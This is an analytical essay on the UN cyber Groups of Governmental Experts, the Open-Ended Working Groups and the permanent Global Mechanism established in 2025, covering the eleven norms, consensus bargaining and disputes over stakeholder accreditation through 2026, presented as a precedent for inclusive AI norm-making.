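# The UN Open-Ended Working Group on ICTs and its permanent mechanism as a model for inclusive AI norm-making

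## Two rival UN cyber groups and their agreed reports, 1998–2021

The United Nations Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) on information and communications technologies was a forum for negotiating how governments should behave in cyberspace. It was "open-ended" in that every UN member state could join. The first group met from 2019 to 2021. The second ran from 2021 to 2025 and ended by agreeing on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. The UN uses "information and communications technologies", or ICTs, where most people would say "cyber". The rules under discussion are mostly norms, which are voluntary standards of state behaviour rather than binding duties under international law. For governments that want UN talks on artificial intelligence, the OEWG is a precedent for including every state.

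Information security reached the UN in 1998, when Russia brought a draft resolution on it to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote (Gavrilovic, Grottola and colleagues, *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations at the United Nations*, 2025). From 2004, small Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) did the drafting. The UN's disarmament office suggests countries for such a group, and the Secretary-General chooses among them, considering geographical and political balance, interest in the topic and how often each country has served on other GGEs. The experts formally only assist the Secretary-General with a study, according to UNIDIR's *Report of the International Security Cyber Issues Workshop Series*, but in practice they negotiate a text with their governments' backing.

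Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, count six GGEs, four of which agreed on a substantive report. The 2004–05 group produced none. The 2010 report was modest, recommending more dialogue, exchanges of information on national laws, and help for less developed countries. In 2013, experts from 15 countries agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of ICTs. In 2015, a group of 20 experts, including some from the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a set of norms, and all member states then committed by consensus, in resolution 70/237, to be guided by that report. The 2016–17 group, which had 25 experts, failed to agree on a report. The last group reported in May 2021.

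Diplomats call the accumulated texts "the framework". Its five pillars are threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures (such as exchanging contact details, so that states are less likely to misread each other in a crisis) and capacity-building (help for states short of skills or equipment).

### The eleven norms, and one of them worked through

The norms of 2015 are brief. In shortened form, and following the wording that the Assembly largely repeated three years later in resolution 73/27, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018), states should:

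1. cooperate on measures that make ICTs more stable and secure;
2. weigh all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to tell who was responsible;
3. not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
4. exchange information, assist each other and prosecute terrorist and criminal uses of ICTs;
5. respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
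6. not damage critical infrastructure, or knowingly support those who do;
7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
8. answer appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
9. safeguard the supply chain, and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions;
10. encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly, and share the remedies;
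11. not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use such teams for attacks.

The sixth norm is the one people tend to quote, and its full text is narrower than the short version. It covers only activity that a state conducts or knowingly supports, that is "contrary to its obligations under international law", and that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public.

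Suppose that, in peacetime, the intelligence service of state A locks the patient records of a hospital network in state B. A conducted the operation. B may decide which of its infrastructure counts as critical, and hospitals clearly qualify. Nothing has physically broken, but doctors cannot work, and the norm covers impairment as well as damage. The legal condition is the most restrictive, because the norm covers only what international law already forbids, and governments disagree about how rules such as sovereignty apply to cyber operations. In wartime, the law of armed conflict permits attacks on some power stations, and an attack that is lawful for that reason would not breach the norm.

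If A has breached the norm, every government can publicly hold it to a standard they have all accepted, and B has grounds to ask other states for help under the eighth norm. B gains no remedy, however. A will probably deny everything, and the second norm then applies.

### The failure of 2017

The reach of a voluntary norm therefore depended on unsettled law, some of which the GGE of 2016–17 tried to settle. Its experts met for four one-week sessions under Karsten Geier, a German diplomat, and finished in June 2017 without agreeing on a report. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) traces the collapse to three proposed additions to the legal principles of 2015. One was a right to respond to internationally wrongful acts, a veiled reference to countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps, short of force, that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law).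 The others were the right of self-defence and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Cuba rejected the additions, and Russia and China reportedly did too.

The American expert, Michele Markoff (2017), had the opposite complaint. In *Explanation of Position*, she judged the final draft too weak on these points to be worth releasing. She concluded that the holdouts believed their states could act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints on their actions", but that is her guess at their motives. By her own account, they argued that discussing self-defence and the law of war would undercut the message that states should settle disputes peacefully. Their objection has some merit, because a recognised right to hit back is worth more to a state with a large cyber force than to one without. Markoff replied that the law also limits the response, so a report that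 omits it removes a restraint. Both points can be true, which may be why redrafting did not settle the disagreement.

Geier told the First Committee in October 2017 that the experts had failed to agree on a report, even though they had largely converged on ways for one state to officially notify another of an incident, templates for rating an incident's severity, and guidance about contact points. He had spent weeks after the last session looking for acceptable terms, and most of the experts, but not all, would have agreed. The earlier reports still stood. In the same remarks, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 19th meeting* (2017), he suggested that a group of 25 might be too large for truly informal exchange and too small to represent the membership. He mentioned an open-ended working group as one of the alternatives already under discussion.

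No successor to the GGE was ready. APC, a network of digital-rights organisations, noted that the Assembly adopted a one-sentence decision to keep the item on its agenda. One commentary at the time was titled *The UN GGE is dead* (ECFR).

### Two resolutions in 2018

A year later Russia and the United States each proposed a resolution. The Russian draft became resolution 73/27, which created the first OEWG. The American draft became resolution 73/266, the UN General Assembly's *Advancing responsible State behaviour in cyberspace in the context of international security* (2018), which revived the GGE. The First Committee approved both on the same day in November, the Russian text by 109 votes to 45 and the American one by 139 to 11. Digital Watch's *UNGA adopts Russian proposal on cybersecurity* reports that the final votes were held separately because the American text was delayed in the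 budget committee over the cost of the experts' meetings.

| | GGE, 2019–2021 | OEWG, 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Resolution 73/266 (US draft) | Resolution 73/27 (Russian draft) |
| Assembly vote | 138 for, 12 against, 16 abstaining (22 December 2018) | 119 for, 46 against, 14 abstaining (5 December 2018) |
| Members | 25 states | Any UN member state |
| Mandate | Study threats, norms and law, starting from the reports of 2010, 2013 and 2015 | Develop the norms further and, if necessary, change or add to them; study a regular UN dialogue; also threats, law, confidence- and capacity-building |
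| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus |
| Outsiders | No seat; the chair consults all member states twice, and regional organisations | NGOs with UN consultative status may register; others attend as observers unless a state objects |

The last entry describes what the UN calls a non-objection basis: a single government can keep such an organisation out.

Russia's case was about membership. According to the United Nations' official account of the debate, *First Committee Approves 27 Texts*, Russia's delegate wanted to end "club agreements" and called any format that left states out a Western illusion of inclusivity. The stated aim of resolution 73/27 is to make the negotiations "more democratic, inclusive and transparent". Cuba also wanted the new group as a route to a binding treaty. Egypt warned against repeating the same discussions and complained that certain states kept resisting efforts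 to codify earlier GGEs' recommendations. Iran objected that another GGE would have the same mandate and selective membership.

The United States objected mainly to the text. Its delegate said the Russian draft cherry-picked from the earlier reports, and Canada and Australia spoke of distortion. Russia replied that its draft contained only language already agreed at the UN. Both descriptions are accurate, at least for the second norm. In the 2015 report, that norm is a single sentence about weighing all the relevant information. Resolution 73/27 puts three more sentences before it, including one saying that states should substantiate their accusations of wrongful acts. Those sentences also come from the 2015 report, but from its passage on international law. Moving them into the norm turns advice on careful judgement into something that also protects accused states. The Russian list has 13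 items because it splits one norm in two and adds another on the role of companies and civil society. The European Union worried instead that the draft's emphasis on sovereignty would make it easier for states to control what their citizens see online.

Japan voted against resolution 73/27 but said that it supported "the proposed inclusive and open process", so a vote against the resolution was not always a vote against open membership.

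The two drafts received 119 and 138 votes in an Assembly of 193, so at least 64 states must have voted for both. Indonesia, Malaysia and Bangladesh called the two groups complementary, Singapore found them compatible, and the Philippines asked the United States and Russia to coordinate to avoid redundancy. Voting for both was not a difficult choice for a mid-sized state, because it preserved the GGE format, which had produced three usable reports, guaranteed the state a seat in the OEWG, and avoided taking sides between the two powers.

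The votes also show an oddity of UN procedure that matters for any later forum. A majority in the General Assembly can create a group over the objections of dozens of members, but if the group's founding text requires consensus, each of those members can then block its report. The Assembly's roll call lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan among the 46 opponents of the OEWG. China's delegate had asked whether such states would get "tickets" to the group, but all of them could take part, and the consensus rule meant they gave up little by losing the vote. The rule also reassured supporters such as Syria, which gave it as a reason for backing the Russian draft.

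### What all states agreed in March 2021

The OEWG elected as chair Jürg Lauber of Switzerland, which had abstained in the vote to create the group. It met in New York in September 2019 and February 2020, and held a three-day consultation with companies, NGOs and academics between the two sessions. The pandemic then prevented it from holding its closing session as planned. After several virtual meetings, the states adopted a report on 12 March 2021, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2021, A/75/816).

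Much of the agreed text reaffirms that international law, including the UN Charter, applies, that the norms are voluntary and do not replace legal duties, and that states should report on how they implement the norms. States had long disagreed over whether to write new norms or implement the existing ones. They concluded that both could proceed in parallel, which let every state keep its position. They took note of a French-led proposal for a permanent forum, the Programme of Action, and left it to the next working group.

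The states also made more specific recommendations. Those that had not yet named a national contact point for cyber incidents should consider doing so, and all should keep looking into a global directory of these contacts. The pandemic prompted the states to stress the protection of hospitals under the critical-infrastructure norms. They also agreed on principles for capacity-building, under which assistance should be politically neutral and unconditional, meet needs that the recipient has identified, respect human rights, and keep the recipient's national policies and plans confidential.

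ICT4Peace's *The OEWG Final Report* (2021) attributes the agreement to splitting the draft into a consensus section and a Chair's summary, which Lauber issued on his own responsibility and which binds nobody. The argument over a treaty went into the summary, with some states calling existing law sufficient and others wanting binding rules, although the agreed section kept one sentence acknowledging the idea of "additional legally binding obligations". Global Partners Digital (2021), a human-rights organisation, observed with regret that most of the contested legal questions also went into the summary: which cyber operations amount to a use of force, when a state may defend itself, and how humanitarian law applies. The states got past the obstacle of 2017 by leaving humanitarian law out of the agreed section entirely.

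The summary also included concerns about governments stockpiling software vulnerabilities, as well as the states' own drafting proposals. Belarus wanted a commitment not to militarise ICTs. Canada had written detailed guidance on the existing norms, for instance that a state notified of an attack from its territory should acknowledge the notice through its contact point. Australia, the United States and four others proposed recording that all states regard medical facilities as critical infrastructure. The agreed text has the softer wording that such infrastructure "may include" them.

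### The experts' report, and what openness had added

The GGE submitted its own consensus report on 28 May 2021 (UN Group of Governmental Experts, 2021). The report built on those of earlier GGEs and added the OEWG's new report to the body of agreed texts. Gavrilovic and colleagues highlight three additions: a further layer of understanding for each of the eleven norms, elements to consider when attributing a cyberattack, and encouragement to name contact points at the policy, diplomatic and technical levels. The experts also agreed on a cautious passage about humanitarian law, noting that it applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles does not legitimise conflict.

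The two reports support a common judgement of the first OEWG, that its open membership brought legitimacy but little new substance. The number of norms stayed at eleven. The open group put guidance on the norms, of the kind Canada had offered it, in an annex, while the closed group included such guidance in its agreed text. The closed group's 25 experts also agreed on a sentence about humanitarian law, which the full membership had been unable to do.

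The comparison is not a clean one, though. The OEWG finished first, the two chairs cooperated closely, and many countries were active in both groups, so the experts may have profited from arguments the larger group had already worn down. A small membership had not saved the GGE of 2017, which broke on the same legal questions. And the judgement fits capacity-building badly. Earlier GGEs had recommended assistance since 2010, but the principles of 2021 deal with the terms on which a recipient can accept it, and that is where one would expect governments without a regular seat among the experts to make a difference. (The states themselves described these principles as an elaboration of "widely accepted" ones, so they were new to this field more than new altogether.)

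The first OEWG gave the experts' norms more legitimacy, although every member state had already agreed in 2015 to be guided by them. Governments that had criticised the GGE as selective or restrictive in 2018, including Iran and Venezuela, could have blocked the OEWG's text but did not. More than 100 delegations spoke during the first OEWG, 66 of them in its last session, whereas the GGE had only 25 seats. It had therefore become much harder for a government to say that others had written the rules. However, speaking is a weak measure of influence, and accepting a norm is no evidence of complying with it.

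The Assembly had created a second OEWG on 31 December 2020, before the first had finished. A year later the United States and Russia, joined by other countries, proposed resolution 76/19, in which the Assembly endorsed both reports and confirmed the new working group as the only forum still running.

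## From a second working group to a permanent forum, 2021–2025

Russia and 17 other states, including China and Cuba, proposed the second OEWG in a 2020 draft resolution. The First Committee approved the draft by 104 votes to 50, with 20 abstentions, as Dominioni and Persi Paoli record, and it became resolution 75/240. Opponents had grounds to object to the timing alone, because the majority created a five-year successor before the first OEWG had reported on what should follow it, even though France and others had already proposed the Programme of Action.

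The Assembly told the new group to work by consensus and, "as a priority", to develop the norms further, changing or adding to them if necessary. It also told the group to establish a regular dialogue, which the first OEWG had only been asked to study. Governments that wanted new rules could therefore cite the same resolution as those that wanted a permanent place to apply the old ones.

### The dispute over stakeholders

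States first argued about the terms on which companies, NGOs and academics could attend. Objections had kept the vast majority of them out of the first OEWG's formal sessions, and some governments wanted better terms this time. The organisational session of June 2021 ended without adopting a programme of work. Nobody objected to the programme in principle, but adopting it would have closed the session and made the attendance rules harder to reopen.

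The chair, Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, found a compromise. States adopted it on 22 April 2022 under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless someone objects by a deadline. A single government could still keep out an organisation that lacked UN consultative status, but the compromise encouraged states to object sparingly and invited them to tell the chair in general terms why they objected. Accredited organisations could attend formal sessions, submit papers and speak in a session set aside for them.

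According to Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025), the request for restraint had little effect. States led by Russia and China kept objecting without explanation, and some governments skipped the stakeholder sessions. Russia complained that certain NGOs and technology companies had used their access to spread propaganda and make unsupported accusations against states.

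### Three progress reports and a directory

The group met for eleven substantive sessions between December 2021 and July 2025 and adopted a progress report by consensus each summer from 2022 to 2024. In 2022 states agreed on little about the future forum except to keep discussing it. In 2023 they agreed on the forum's basic principles and the rules for a directory of national contacts. In 2024 they added a list of eight voluntary confidence-building measures, a draft checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms, and an outline of the permanent forum.

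Gafoor sent delegations specific questions before sessions and took the easier points first. Dominioni and Persi Paoli credit this method with much of the agreement, though it also left the hardest questions for the final year.

The directory, which opened on 9 May 2024, was the group's main practical product. Russia claims credit for the initiative that created it. Each participating government names diplomatic and technical contacts, and the UN Secretariat tests them with a "ping" every six months. In March 2025 Gafoor, UN bodies and interested states ran four days of simulations.

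In the earlier example of the locked hospital records, officials in state B could use the directory to find their counterparts in state A and ask for help at once. That matters most if the attackers are criminals using networks in A, not A's government. But the directory is voluntary, and in July 2025 states were still urging those without a contact to name one "as soon as possible". They were also discussing a standard template for messages, which some feared would slow people down in an emergency.

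### Two plans for a permanent forum

The Programme of Action was to be a standing forum for carrying out what states had already agreed. *Towards a regular institutional dialogue on international ICT security* (Mráz, Kastelic and Persi Paoli, 2024) lists the activities states proposed for a future forum, including mapping the difficulties countries face in applying the framework, voluntary reporting on progress, and matching offers of help with requests.

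The best argument for concentrating on such work is that many governments could not yet carry out the eleven existing norms, and a state with no incident-response team would gain little from a twelfth norm. Singapore, which wanted to leave room for new norms, said in 2025 that states need to apply the existing ones to find out which others they need. With a permanent forum, states would also avoid fighting over a new mandate every few years.

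Russia, Belarus and several partners proposed a permanent decision-making OEWG that could negotiate further commitments, including binding ones. Their case is that voluntary norms are weak because they give a victim state no remedy. Cuba argued that binding obligations would fill gaps in the law and set clear duties for every state. A forum devoted to implementation might never negotiate such obligations, although resolution 75/240 had made developing rules a priority.

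One objection to negotiating a treaty is that the talks could weaken the law that already applies. Global Partners Digital notes that in March 2023 Russia and Iran made accountability for peacetime attacks on critical infrastructure conditional on a binding agreement. On that view, an attacker might escape accountability for as long as the talks lasted.

Each camp took its plan to the General Assembly in December 2022. France's text, resolution 77/37, had 74 sponsors and passed by 156 votes to 7, with 14 abstentions. In it, the Assembly asked for a report on how the Programme of Action might work and raised the possibility of founding it at a separate conference. Russia's text, resolution 77/36, had 28 sponsors and passed by 112 votes to 52, with 8 abstentions. It called on states to work out all such proposals by consensus within the OEWG. At least 75 states must have voted for both texts.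 The Assembly returned to the French-led plan in 2023 with resolution 78/16, which Mráz and colleagues count among the texts that prepared the ground for a permanent forum.

The two votes in 2022 revived the possibility of parallel forums, which small delegations had found hard to staff after 2018. Dominioni and Persi Paoli judge that this prospect pushed governments towards a single design. By March 2023 Russia was also speaking in favour of a permanent forum, which helped agreement and left the forum's purpose as the main dispute. India, the United Kingdom and South Africa were among the states that saw no need to choose between applying existing rules and developing new ones.

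### How the plans became one

In July 2023 states agreed that the future forum would be permanent, state-led and "single-track", meaning that there would be no competing forum. A year later they set out most of its design in Annex C of the third progress report (A/79/214). They provisionally called it the "Open-Ended Action-Oriented Permanent Mechanism". "Open-ended" came from the OEWG, and "action-oriented" reflected the Programme of Action's emphasis on practical work.

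The forum's design also took its emphasis on implementation and its periodic reviews from the Programme of Action, and its plenary sessions open to every state from the OEWG. The forum may both carry out the framework and develop it further, so neither side had to give up its main aim. The Assembly endorsed Annex C in resolution 79/237.

States waited until the last year to decide which subjects the working groups would cover and what access stakeholders would have. They settled both in Annex I of the final report (UN General Assembly document A/80/257). The two annexes together contain the forum's rules.

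Under Annex C, the forum takes "all decisions based on the principle of consensus". Brazil had asked how to prevent states from misusing consensus as a veto. Some governments wanted a majority vote as a fallback when states disagreed over a stakeholder, but the agreed text does not include one.

**Plenary sessions.** All member states meet for one week a year and go through the framework's five pillars.

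Two thematic groups share a second week. One deals with "specific challenges" in ICT security and the other with capacity-building, and each may draw on all five pillars. Experts nominated by states brief delegates, who then discuss a rotating list of issues. People can attend online or in person, which makes the meetings informal under UN practice. The groups' facilitators can send draft recommendations to the plenary. The forum can also create temporary groups by consensus.

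A conference will review the forum every five years, starting in 2030, and decide how many thematic groups to hold over the following four years and on what subjects.

**Stakeholders.** NGOs with UN consultative status need only tell the secretariat they want to take part. Other organisations apply during an annual window and are accredited if no state objects. Accreditation lasts for the five-year cycle and covers plenary sessions and review conferences. Accredited organisations have a right to speak in dedicated sessions and can sometimes speak after states if time allows, but their contributions must be "apolitical in nature".

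A state that objects to admitting an organisation must tell the chair, but need not give a reason. The chair shares any information the state provides with all member states, then consults informally for up to three months and reports to the next plenary. This makes the objection more visible and gives other states time to argue against it. However, the chair can propose admitting the organisation only if there is consensus to do so. That consensus must include the objecting state, which can therefore keep the organisation out indefinitely.

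Suppose that in December the capacity-building group works out a form for requesting help during a cyberattack. The group's facilitator sends the form to the plenary as a draft recommendation the following July. If 192 states support it and one objects, the plenary cannot adopt it. The supporters can still use the form among themselves, but it does not become part of the agreed framework.

### The bargaining of July 2025

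The final session ran from 7 to 11 July 2025. Gafoor's first draft proposed three thematic groups, on resilience and threats, international law, and capacity-building. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* shows how the proposed legal group divided states. The European Union and Australia opposed it, even though they wanted the report to say more about international law, because the subject was part of all the other topics. The United States feared that some governments would use the group to pursue a treaty, and Zimbabwe did say that it could help draft a comprehensive legal instrument.

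Egypt replied that nobody should assume the outcome of a discussion that had not begun, and that any recommendation would need consensus. The second point is strong, because the United States could have blocked any recommendation it opposed. But it could not have prevented years of treaty discussion in a UN group created for legal questions, and that may have been its real worry.

France suggested three groups that would each cut across the pillars, and many Western governments supported the idea. Gafoor then reduced the number to two and dropped the legal group. The African Group, Egypt, Brazil, Colombia and Russia regretted its loss. He kept the capacity-building group, although the United States and Canada had argued against it. Ghana and Russia complained that the other group, on "specific challenges", lacked a clear task.

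States made many smaller changes between the drafts.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | ICTs for "exclusively" peaceful purposes | "Exclusively" deleted; use should also be consistent with international law |
| Use of force | A cyber operation may qualify if its scale and effects match those of other uses of force | No definition |
| New norms | Recommendation to compile and circulate proposals | States may develop norms over time; no such recommendation |
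| Checklist for the existing norms | Adoption | Further discussion |
| Critical infrastructure | A list of specific sectors | No list; each state decides what is critical |

Neither side got everything it wanted. Iran, Cuba and China had defended the word "exclusively", while the EU, the United Kingdom and others had wanted the passage on the use of force. Russia and Iran blocked the checklist, but Russia failed to get stronger language on new rules. El Salvador pointed out that states had already agreed in 2024 to name sectors such as health, energy and water, so the final report was a step back on this subject.

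States also disagreed over money. The African and Arab groups wanted a UN fund to help poorer countries build their defences and take part in the talks. The United States opposed any operational role for the UN, citing the organisation's financial crisis. States agreed to keep discussing the fund.

States also bargained over the Global Mechanism's name. France wanted it to mention advancing responsible state behaviour, while Iran and Russia preferred the OEWG's phrase about security "of and in the use of" ICTs. The full name is 25 words long because it joins the traditional title of the UN's agenda item on information security to France's phrase.

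The group adopted the report on 11 July. The United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025) records the reservations governments then made, including some incompatible readings of what they had just agreed. Russia expected the new forum to work on binding rules, among other things, and rejected the "automatic and unconditional" application of existing law. Israel saw no need for a new binding instrument. The report accommodates both by mentioning possible additional obligations "if appropriate". Eleven states, including Russia, China and Iran, were disappointed by what they saw as a bias towards implementing existing norms. The United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs over references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, but it welcomed the single forum.

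### What consensus cost

Global Partners Digital said the outcome was possibly "the lowest common denominator" and accused governments that support human rights and international law of conceding too easily. Its strongest evidence is the legal section. Australia, Brazil, Ireland and El Salvador all said that the text did not reflect five years of discussion. States removed a reference to a resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations in wartime, which the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent had adopted by consensus in October 2024. They also left human rights law out of the list of legal subjects they had discussed.

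The organisation overstates its case when it reports that Gafoor removed agreed language reaffirming that international law applies. In the adopted report, states still reaffirm that the law, "in particular the Charter", is applicable. The report also quotes the experts' cautious 2021 sentence on humanitarian law and names that law among the subjects discussed, an addition that both Switzerland and the United States welcomed. States kept the general principle but agreed on little about how to apply it, which is roughly where they had stood in 2021.

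Defenders of the deal valued the forum itself. Egypt was "deeply disappointed" with parts of the report but joined the consensus because its priority was to avoid a gap or competing initiatives. Switzerland conceded that the group had made no breakthrough on the most contentious issues, but credited it with keeping the dialogue going and producing practical results. After the rival votes of 2018 and 2022, a second split was a realistic danger. Avoiding it was worth accepting some weak paragraphs, especially for countries that cannot staff two sets of talks.

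The weakness of that defence is that the consensus rule also makes the omissions hard to correct. The Arab Group said it would try to change the arrangements on international law at the review conference, and would ask for a round table on the subject in the meantime. To get a permanent legal group in 2030, it will need the agreement of the same governments that opposed one in 2025. A majority in the General Assembly could still create a separate body, as majorities had done before, but that would end the single track that made the compromise attractive.

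Gafoor asked states not to reopen the agreement that autumn and to support a single procedural resolution, which Singapore would submit. The Assembly formally established the Global Mechanism in December 2025, in resolution 80/16.

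## The permanent forum's first year and the record of open membership, 2026

The Global Mechanism first met on 30 and 31 March 2026. States elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, as chair for two years. They did so by acclamation, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026), but Russia complained that the UN's disarmament office had steered the nomination and left states too little say.

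Procedure took up much of the session. López had drafted an agenda for the July plenary around the five pillars. Iran and Russia wanted one item to follow paragraph 9 of the 2024 agreement more closely, and the EU and Canada replied that singling out a paragraph would mean renegotiating the deal. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* also describes a longer argument about who should co-facilitate the two thematic groups. The co-facilitators will steer the discussions, so the choice affects what the groups can produce.

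López proposed consulting states and then appointing two co-facilitators for each group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Her supporters included the EU, the United States, Egypt, Senegal and Nigeria. Egypt and Senegal warned that delay would waste the months before July. Russia, Iran, China, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba wanted all states to approve the names by consensus. Russia added that an even split still favours developed countries, which make up less than a fifth of the UN's membership. The session ended without agreement on the agenda or the appointments, as Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* (2026) reports.

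López then made the appointments herself, in a letter of 29 June. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) sets out the result:

| Thematic group | Topic | Co-facilitators from |
|---|---|---|
| Specific challenges | Emerging ICT threats, and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure | Australia and Egypt |
| Capacity-building | Basic capacities for protecting critical infrastructure and carrying out the framework | Malaysia and the Netherlands |

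UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, drafted this summary with AI tools and then had people check it. The UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the July plenary, lists the same four countries, but the topics and pairings come only from UNIDIR's summary. The summary also understates the opposition, which it describes as "some states", with Nicaragua and Venezuela as examples. In the transcript, Nicaragua speaks for itself and seven other governments: Burkina Faso, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The eight dissociated themselves from the procedure and refused to accept it as a precedent. Russia went further and said it did not recognise the decision.

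Iran had the best argument on this side. An early draft of the 2025 agreement let the chair appoint the facilitators, and negotiators removed the provision because it lacked consensus. This is good evidence that states never expressly gave the chair this power. It does not prove that they denied it to her, because in March they had confirmed that the General Assembly's rules of procedure apply to the forum with the necessary changes, and her supporters relied on the Assembly's usual practice. López had not asked the plenary to decide anything, so the objectors had nothing to block, but they can still block the groups' recommendations there.

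The plenary of 20–24 July adopted an agenda for both 2026 and 2027 without objection. Iran and Russia seem to have won the point they raised in March, because the disputed item, as López read it out, cites the 2024 agreement "including in particular paragraph 9".

The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. UNIDIR's summary links to López's letters on the groups' topics (31 August) and guiding questions (16 November). At the end of the July plenary, she asked delegations not to turn consensus into "an endless negotiation over every word" of her proposals.

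### Fifty blocked organisations

Companies, universities and NGOs could apply for accreditation from 7 to 30 April, and states had until 20 May to object. The Netherlands told the plenary that states had blocked 50 of 92 applicants. Tech Policy Press gives the same figures and attributes 43 of the objections to Russia. The EU also counted 50 blocked organisations, but out of 70 applicants. NAIIS (2026), a Russian association that won accreditation, also gives a total of 70 applicants, citing the forum's secretariat. The lower total may leave out NGOs with UN consultative status, which need no approval under the agreed rules. Russia's 43 objections would be 47% of 92 applicants or 61% of 70, which may be why Switzerland spoke of "almost half" and the United Kingdom of "more than half" in the same debate.

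On either count, states were stricter than they had been for the second OEWG. They had admitted 54 of 86 organisations to that group, according to CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*, and blocked the other 37%.

Russia's targets in 2026 included a cyber law centre at the University of Łódź in Poland, four Italian organisations, and six bodies that had been accredited to the OEWG. The EU Institute for Security Studies, which had trained delegates and organised side events, was also among the 50.

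Russia defended its objections on the grounds that every state had agreed to the rule allowing them and that the same rules require outside contributions to be apolitical. It said the organisations it refused had made unfounded accusations about who was behind cyberattacks or had spread propaganda. Estonia answered that criticising a government's conduct is not propaganda, and Poland said that the Łódź centre did not do what Russia described. Russia's explanation may fit some of the 43, but Russia gave the plenary the same one for all of them, and nobody can check it case by case.

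Russia also complained that others had blocked Russian organisations. Estonia confirmed that it had objected, on behalf of the EU, to Positive Technologies, a Russian cybersecurity company. It cited EU sanctions against the company's parent group and a licence administered by the FSB, Russia's security service. Both sides therefore use the veto on political grounds, though the EU used it once and published its reasons.

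López consulted the eight objecting states and invited them to talk to the organisations concerned, but none changed its position. In the opening debate, speakers identified only Russia and the EU's members as objectors.

The exclusions matter for open membership because small governments rely most on outside experts. New Zealand told the plenary that it does not always have ready access to international specialists because it is small and isolated. Kiribati, which had built its national strategy with technical partners, accepted the right to object but said an objection was meant to start a conversation, "not to quietly close a door". China replied that it supported NGO participation in principle and that the issue was whether NGOs respected the agreed procedure.

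A veto in one process does not always keep an organisation out of the next. Digital Watch's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns* lists the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of 874 teams in 118 countries, and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations among the bodies that states vetoed for the second OEWG. The UN transcript shows that both spoke in July 2026, when 14 accredited organisations asked for the floor in the session set aside for them. The Moscow institute argued for a binding treaty. Organisations without accreditation can still exert influence by training officials and sharing expertise, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies.

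States have not settled whether the 50 unaccredited organisations can attend the thematic groups in December. Canada, Colombia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom say they can, because the groups are informal and unaccredited organisations attended similar OEWG meetings in May 2024. Thirty-five stakeholders endorsed the same view in a joint statement published by Global Partners Digital (2026). Iran, Cuba and China want the plenary's rules to apply, and Russia would admit only expert briefers chosen from accredited NGOs.

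The agreed text on the website of UNODA, the UN disarmament office, ties accreditation to "substantive plenary sessions and review conferences", which favours Canada's reading. China argues, more practically, that if the groups admit people whom the plenary has excluded, some governments will distrust the results and the groups will become little more than workshops. Given the consensus rule, China and its partners could bring this about themselves.

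### Who used the open seats

The fullest participation figures come from UNIDIR's study of the second OEWG, which covers 3,210 statements by states over eleven sessions (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026, *Introduction*). The number of states speaking rose moderately over the four years and ranged from 71 to 92 a session. Fewer than half of the UN's 193 members therefore spoke in each session, although the count leaves out governments that let a regional group speak for them.

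African states account for much of the increase. *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) found that twice as many of them spoke in some sessions as in earlier ones. The number of Eastern European states that spoke rose less, and fewer Latin American, Caribbean and Western states spoke towards the end. The study also found that more states spoke in the sessions for general discussion than in those where states negotiated a report. Some of the newcomers may therefore have been absent, or silent, when delegations settled the wording.

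Women gave 37% of the statements in the first session and 55% in the sixth, and their share stayed above half until the group ended in 2025. At the July 2026 plenary they gave 162 of 324. Dominioni and Persi Paoli credit part of the change to the Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship, which trains women diplomats and officials and brings them to the talks. Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom support it. A delegate from Mauritius told the plenary that it had made participation possible for women from developing countries, including her own. The credit is plausible, but UNIDIR runs the fellowship and is partly judging its own work. (Four governments and Microsoft support the UNIDIR programme that produced the study, as Dominioni and Persi Paoli acknowledge.)

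Evidence on sponsored delegates is weaker. Saudi Arabia and the disarmament office launched a programme for representatives during the July session. The UN transcript of López's closing remarks shows that she thanked the states that had helped delegations from developing countries to attend, but did not say how many people they had supported. Without a total, nobody can tell how far attendance depends on a few donors. Such dependence is a bigger risk for a permanent forum than for one that ends after five years.

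Delegations can also attend without being able to take part fully. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) argues that a delegation is "formally included and practically excluded" if it cannot follow a technical exchange in its working language or staff two groups at once. Colombia asked for simultaneous interpretation in the thematic groups for this reason. Online attendance should help with travel costs, but not with staff shortages.

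### What the talks produced

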